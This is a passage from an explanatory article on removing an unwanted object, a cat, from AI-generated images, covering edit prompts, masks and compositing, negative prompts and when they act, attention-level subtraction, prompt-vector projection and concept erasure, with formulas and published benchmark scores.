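If a picture is good apart from the cat, editing it may be easier than starting again. OpenAI's example prompt for removing an object is "Remove the flower from man's hand. Do not change anything else." Unlike a prompt for a new picture, an edit prompt has to name the unwanted object so that the model can find it.

The request should still be an instruction to remove the cat rather than a description of a picture without one. In an example from *NeIn*, a 2024 study of image editing, the request was "no tree in the image", and the editing models added more trees, which hid part of a cathedral. Those models are now old, but "remove the cat" is no harder to type than "no cat".

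Developers can also show the model where the cat is. They can send a mask, which marks the area to redraw, or use the markup feature in Images 2.6 by drawing a circle around the cat on a transparent layer the same size as the picture. With markup, the prompt should refer to the circle and ask the model to remove both the cat and the circle. OpenAI suggests starting with low complexity for a small edit like this and checking that nothing else has changed.

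An editing model that removes an object must invent whatever the object was hiding. This should be easy for a cat on a plain windowsill, but harder when the object is a large part of the scene. Ko and colleagues show an example in which three editing models all failed to remove a window. Such models learn to preserve the structure of the input picture, so they do badly when removing something requires rebuilding the scene.

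*VSF* (Guo and Du, 2025) tested editing on a deliberately hard set of 200 prompts, where the unwanted thing was usually an essential part of the main object, such as the wheels of a bicycle. Without editing, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.195 out of 1 for leaving out the unwanted thing. Editing its pictures with another model raised this to 0.488, but the score for keeping the rest of the prompt fell from 0.990 to 0.875. Generation and editing together took about 55 seconds. Removing a cat from a kitchen should be much easier than removing the wheels from a bicycle, so these scores probably understate how well editing would work on the cat.

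Repeated edits can also change details that the user wanted to keep, as OpenAI warns in its guide to Images 2.5. For example, if each edit had a 95% chance of leaving a face unchanged, the face would still be unchanged after five edits only 77% of the time. Users can reduce the number of successive edits by requesting all the changes at once or by starting each attempt from the original picture.

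Where part of a picture must stay exactly the same, both guides recommend compositing, which means copying the edited area into the original:

final = m × edited + (1 − m) × original

Here m is 1 for pixels inside the chosen area and 0 outside it. Pixels outside the area stay the same, though a seam may show if the edit also changed the lighting. The area has to include the cat's shadow and any reflection, or they will remain in the final picture.

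Editing a cat out of one picture doesn't make the next picture less likely to contain one, so someone who generates pictures of kitchens every day would have to keep editing cats out.

### What users of closed products can't reach

Anyone using ChatGPT can reword a prompt, make several pictures or request an edit. Developers using OpenAI's API can also add a detector, a mask or markup. But the settings OpenAI lists for Images 2.6 don't include a negative prompt or a guidance weight. Typing "negative prompt: cat" into ChatGPT only adds those words to the request, and a language model may treat them the same as "no cats".

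The remaining methods require control over how the model generates images or over its weights, which in practice means running an open model or using a service that offers these controls.

### How does a negative prompt work?

A negative prompt changes one term in the guidance formula given earlier:

e = e_u + w(e_c − e_u)

The prediction e_c uses the prompt, and e_u uses an empty one. To steer away from cats, the user puts "cat" in place of the empty prompt. Writing e_neg for the prediction with "cat" gives

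e = e_neg + w(e_c − e_neg)

which rearranges to

e = e_c + (w − 1)(e_c − e_neg)

The sampler starts from the prediction for the kitchen and moves further away from the prediction for a cat. At w = 7.5, it adds 6.5 times the difference between them. The network doesn't have to process a negation, because the user enters only the word "cat" and the formula does the subtraction.

At w = 1, the last term is zero and e equals e_c, so the negative prompt has no effect. This matters for fast models made by distillation, which trains a model to imitate a slower one and finish a picture in about one to eight steps. Users normally run these models with the prompt's prediction alone, which is the same as w = 1.

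Raising the guidance weight on a fast image model tends to spoil the picture. Guo and Du tried w = 2.8 with four steps on the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They asked for a Canadian winter landscape, with "lake" as the negative prompt. The lake stayed, and the trees turned garish colours. Higher weights also require a second prediction at every step, which roughly doubles the running time.

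In the same idealised form as ordinary guidance, a negative prompt makes the probability of a picture x proportional to

p(x | kitchen)^w / p(x | cat)^(w−1)

Suppose that 5.4% of kitchens have a cat and that the prompt "cat" produces one 95% of the time. If "cat" and "no cat" are the only two possible pictures, the formula predicts cats in 0.3% of kitchens at w = 1.5 and in about one in two million at w = 3. Real negative prompts are much less effective, partly because the sampler has to subtract the cat before the picture shows where the cat will be.

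Replacing the usual empty prompt with "cat" can also change the rest of the picture. Guidance then strengthens whatever makes kitchens different from pictures of cats, rather than from pictures in general. If kitchens and pictures of cats both often have soft light and cushions, guidance no longer pushes as strongly towards those features, and the kitchen may look colder.

### When does it act?

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined this step by step in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*. They generated each picture in 30 steps with Stable Diffusion 2, a 2022 model, and recorded which parts of the picture each word influenced.

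When the ordinary prompt included a woman with glasses, the word "glasses" acted on her face within the first four steps, but when the word was in the negative prompt instead, it didn't do so until the eighth. The network makes a separate prediction for each prompt from the same noisy picture, and the two predictions affect each other only through subtraction. The word in the negative prompt therefore can't act on a face until the picture contains one that could have glasses.

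Across ten pairs of prompts, the influence of nouns in the negative prompt peaked at about the fifth step, while that of adjectives such as "rusty" levelled off at about the tenth, once there was an object for them to describe.

Using a negative prompt only at the start of generation can produce the forbidden object. In one example, a picture generated without a negative prompt had no glasses. When the researchers used "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps and then removed it, the picture had glasses.

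In their explanation, if the sampler subtracts a glasses-shaped pattern from an almost blank area, it leaves a glasses-shaped mark, which the network's next predictions tend to turn into glasses. The subtraction cancels this tendency while the negative prompt stays on. But each prediction closely resembles the one before, with a cosine similarity of up to 99.5% during the first 25 steps, so the tendency continues after the negative prompt is gone.

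The researchers checked the first part on five pairs of prompts and found that the negative prompt did push the ordinary prediction towards the forbidden object. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, from 2025, describes a use for this effect. Its negative prompts push a model towards unusual pictures, where an unexpected object can be welcome.

A negative prompt also fails if it starts too late. In one example, a negative prompt that began at the first step took about ten steps to remove the object, while one that began at the sixth took about four. One that began after the eleventh step couldn't remove the object at all because the shapes had already settled.

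Ban and colleagues therefore used the negative prompt only from step 5 to step 15. They took 1,000 prompts from each of six datasets, generated pictures with five different seeds, and tried to remove objects that had appeared:

| When the negative prompt was on | Object removed, according to GPT-4V | Object removed, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 63% | 80% |
| Steps 5 to 15 | 54% | 65% |

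A caption in the paper swaps the labels of these two rows, but the ratios it reports fit only this reading. The shorter period removed fewer objects but preserved more of the picture. People judged its result closer to the original than the every-step result in 88% of comparisons, and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, did so in 83%.

It therefore makes sense to leave the negative prompt on throughout if you only want the cat gone, but if you like the rest of the kitchen, it's better to start by using the prompt only in the middle steps. The cat will often remain either way, so it still makes sense to generate a few pictures and check them.

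### Subtracting the cat inside the model

Newer methods do the subtraction earlier, inside the network's attention calculation, which also lets them work on fast models. Ordinary attention can't give a word a negative weight, so Guo and Du reverse the sign of the vectors that come from the negative prompt:

output = Σ hᵢvᵢ − a Σ gⱼuⱼ

Here the v's come from the prompt and the u's from "cat", while h and g are their weights in a given region. The number a sets the strength. The method subtracts more of "cat" from a region that is starting to look like a cat than from an empty stretch of wall, because "cat" has a larger weight there. An ordinary negative prompt uses the same strength everywhere.

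Guo and Du tested this on the same hard prompts as the editing method. A language model scored the pictures from 0 to 1:

| Method | Unwanted part left out | Rest of the prompt followed | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 0.195 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Reversed sign, gentle setting | 0.420 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| Generate, then edit | 0.488 | 0.875 | 0.958 |
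| Reversed sign, strong setting | 0.545 | 0.870 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4o | 0.705 | 0.978 | 0.954 |

The strong setting removed more than editing did and took about 3 seconds instead of 55, but it damaged the rest of the picture about as much. People checked only ten of the prompts, with two pictures each, so the exact scores are uncertain. GPT-4o's image generator, a closed system that OpenAI released in 2025, did better than all the open methods, so the lack of a negative prompt may matter less to ChatGPT users than it seems.

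Ko and colleagues try to limit the damage by subtracting only what the cat doesn't share with the kitchen. Let z be the attention output for "a kitchen" and n the output for "cat". They split n into a part that points in the same direction as z and a part at right angles to it, then subtract only the second:

z′ = z − a[n − ((n · z) / (z · z)) z]

For example, take z = (1, 0) and n = (0.8, 0.6), with a = 1. Ordinary subtraction gives (0.2, −0.6), which loses most of the kitchen. The part of n that it shares with z is (0.8, 0), so the method subtracts only the rest, (0, 0.6), and gets (1, −0.6). This keeps the kitchen at full strength and still pushes away from the cat.

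On the 200 cases of recurring objects, this method raised the share of FLUX-dev's pictures without the object from 14.38% to 86.88%. Of all the tests, these cases are the closest match to the unrequested cat. A question-answering model judged the pictures, but it agreed with people 91% of the time on whether an object was absent. People also preferred this method's results to those of the other methods compared, by 18.78% over the runner-up.

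It is harder to judge how much the method lowers image quality. Ko and colleagues report a good balance between removing the object, following the prompt and keeping the image attractive, but the user still has to set the strength, a. They used a = 4 for FLUX-dev and a = 2 for the faster FLUX-schnell, and the best setting for cats may be different.

### Changing the prompt's vectors

Another approach changes the text encoder's output rather than the attention step. In the earlier bakery example, Park and colleagues' method starts with a language model's descriptions of bakeries with and without bread. It encodes each set and finds the main direction that the set's vectors share.

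Let x be the original prompt's vector. P_S is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector along the wanted direction, and P_B does the same for the unwanted one. The new vector is

x′ = (I − P_B)P_S x + P_S(I − P_B)x

where I leaves a vector unchanged. The first term keeps what fits the wanted scene and then removes any remaining bread. The second does these in the opposite order, which Park and colleagues say restores some of the bakery's style.

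The gains from Park and colleagues' method depend on the prompt's wording. FLUX.1's score rose from 0.450 to 0.951 on prompts with "empty" but fell from 0.845 to 0.765 on prompts with "missing". On prompts with "no", NAG, an existing attention method, scored 0.942, compared with 0.802 for Park and colleagues' method. Average picture quality hardly changed with their method and fell slightly with NAG.

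The size of the overall gain is uncertain. FLUX.1 with the method averaged 0.842 in the main comparison but 0.556 in a later comparison of the method's parts, which evidently used a different test. The results also vary with the quality of the extra descriptions, from 0.503 to 0.711 depending on which language model wrote them, how the researchers prompted it, and how they chose among its answers.

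To remove an unrequested cat with this method, the user must first notice that the model keeps adding cats, then write a prompt such as "a kitchen without a cat". But the method needs no training and adds little time to each picture.

### Erasing the cat from the weights

Concept erasure changes the model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen object or style. One common method starts with two copies of the model and freezes one of them. It then trains the other so that its prediction for "cat" matches

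e_u − s(e_cat − e_u)

where both predictions on the right come from the frozen copy and s sets the strength. This is the guidance formula with a negative weight. After training, the word "cat" steers the picture away from cats, and the user doesn't need a negative prompt.

A second kind of method edits the weights directly, without a long training run. In attention, a matrix W turns the text encoder's vector for each word into the vector that the picture uses. If c is the vector for "cat", scaled to length 1, then replacing W with

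W′ = W(I − ccᵀ)

makes W′c equal to zero, so "cat" no longer contributes anything.

The same edit affects every word whose vector overlaps with c. Suppose the vector for "lion" also has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with "cat". The new matrix gives "lion" the output that the old matrix would give for "lion" minus 0.6 times "cat", so lions lose whatever the two words had in common, which may include fur, whiskers and face shape. More careful methods add a penalty for changing other words, but this protects only the words included in the penalty.

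How the edit affects "catwalk" depends on the text encoder. If the encoder has a single code for the whole word, the edit may hardly affect it. If it splits the word into "cat" and "walk", the edit could weaken the prompt for a fashion show. The surrounding words also change each vector, so a developer would have to generate some images of catwalks to find out.

Park and colleagues compared several erasure methods on artists' styles rather than objects. After RECE erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average score from the reward model PickScore fell from 21.7 to 18.5. With MACE on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the score rose from 20.3 to 20.9. On FLUX.1, another method barely reduced the pictures' similarity to prompts that named Picasso, from 0.473 to 0.464. So erasure can damage the pictures or leave most of the style in place.

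That comparison doesn't measure harm to related styles or whether an erased style comes back. An erased cat might return if a user asked for "a small purring pet with whiskers" instead of a cat, or supplied a photograph of a cat as a starting point. Further training on ordinary pictures could also teach the model to draw cats again, since many of those pictures would contain them.

A more basic problem with unrequested cats is that both methods change what the model does with the word "cat", which the prompt "a kitchen" doesn't contain. Wu and colleagues found that other unrequested objects can come from a related word or from the rest of the scene. A model might therefore fail to draw a cat on request but still add one to a kitchen. To prevent this, the developer would also have to train on prompts like "a kitchen", then count the cats in new kitchen images to check that it worked.

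Erasure also removes the cat for people who want one. Someone running an open model can keep the original weights and switch between the two versions, but a company that erased cats from a public product would get complaints from users who want them. Correcting the reward or the training data makes more sense for a company, because it can make unrequested cats rarer while the model still draws them when asked.
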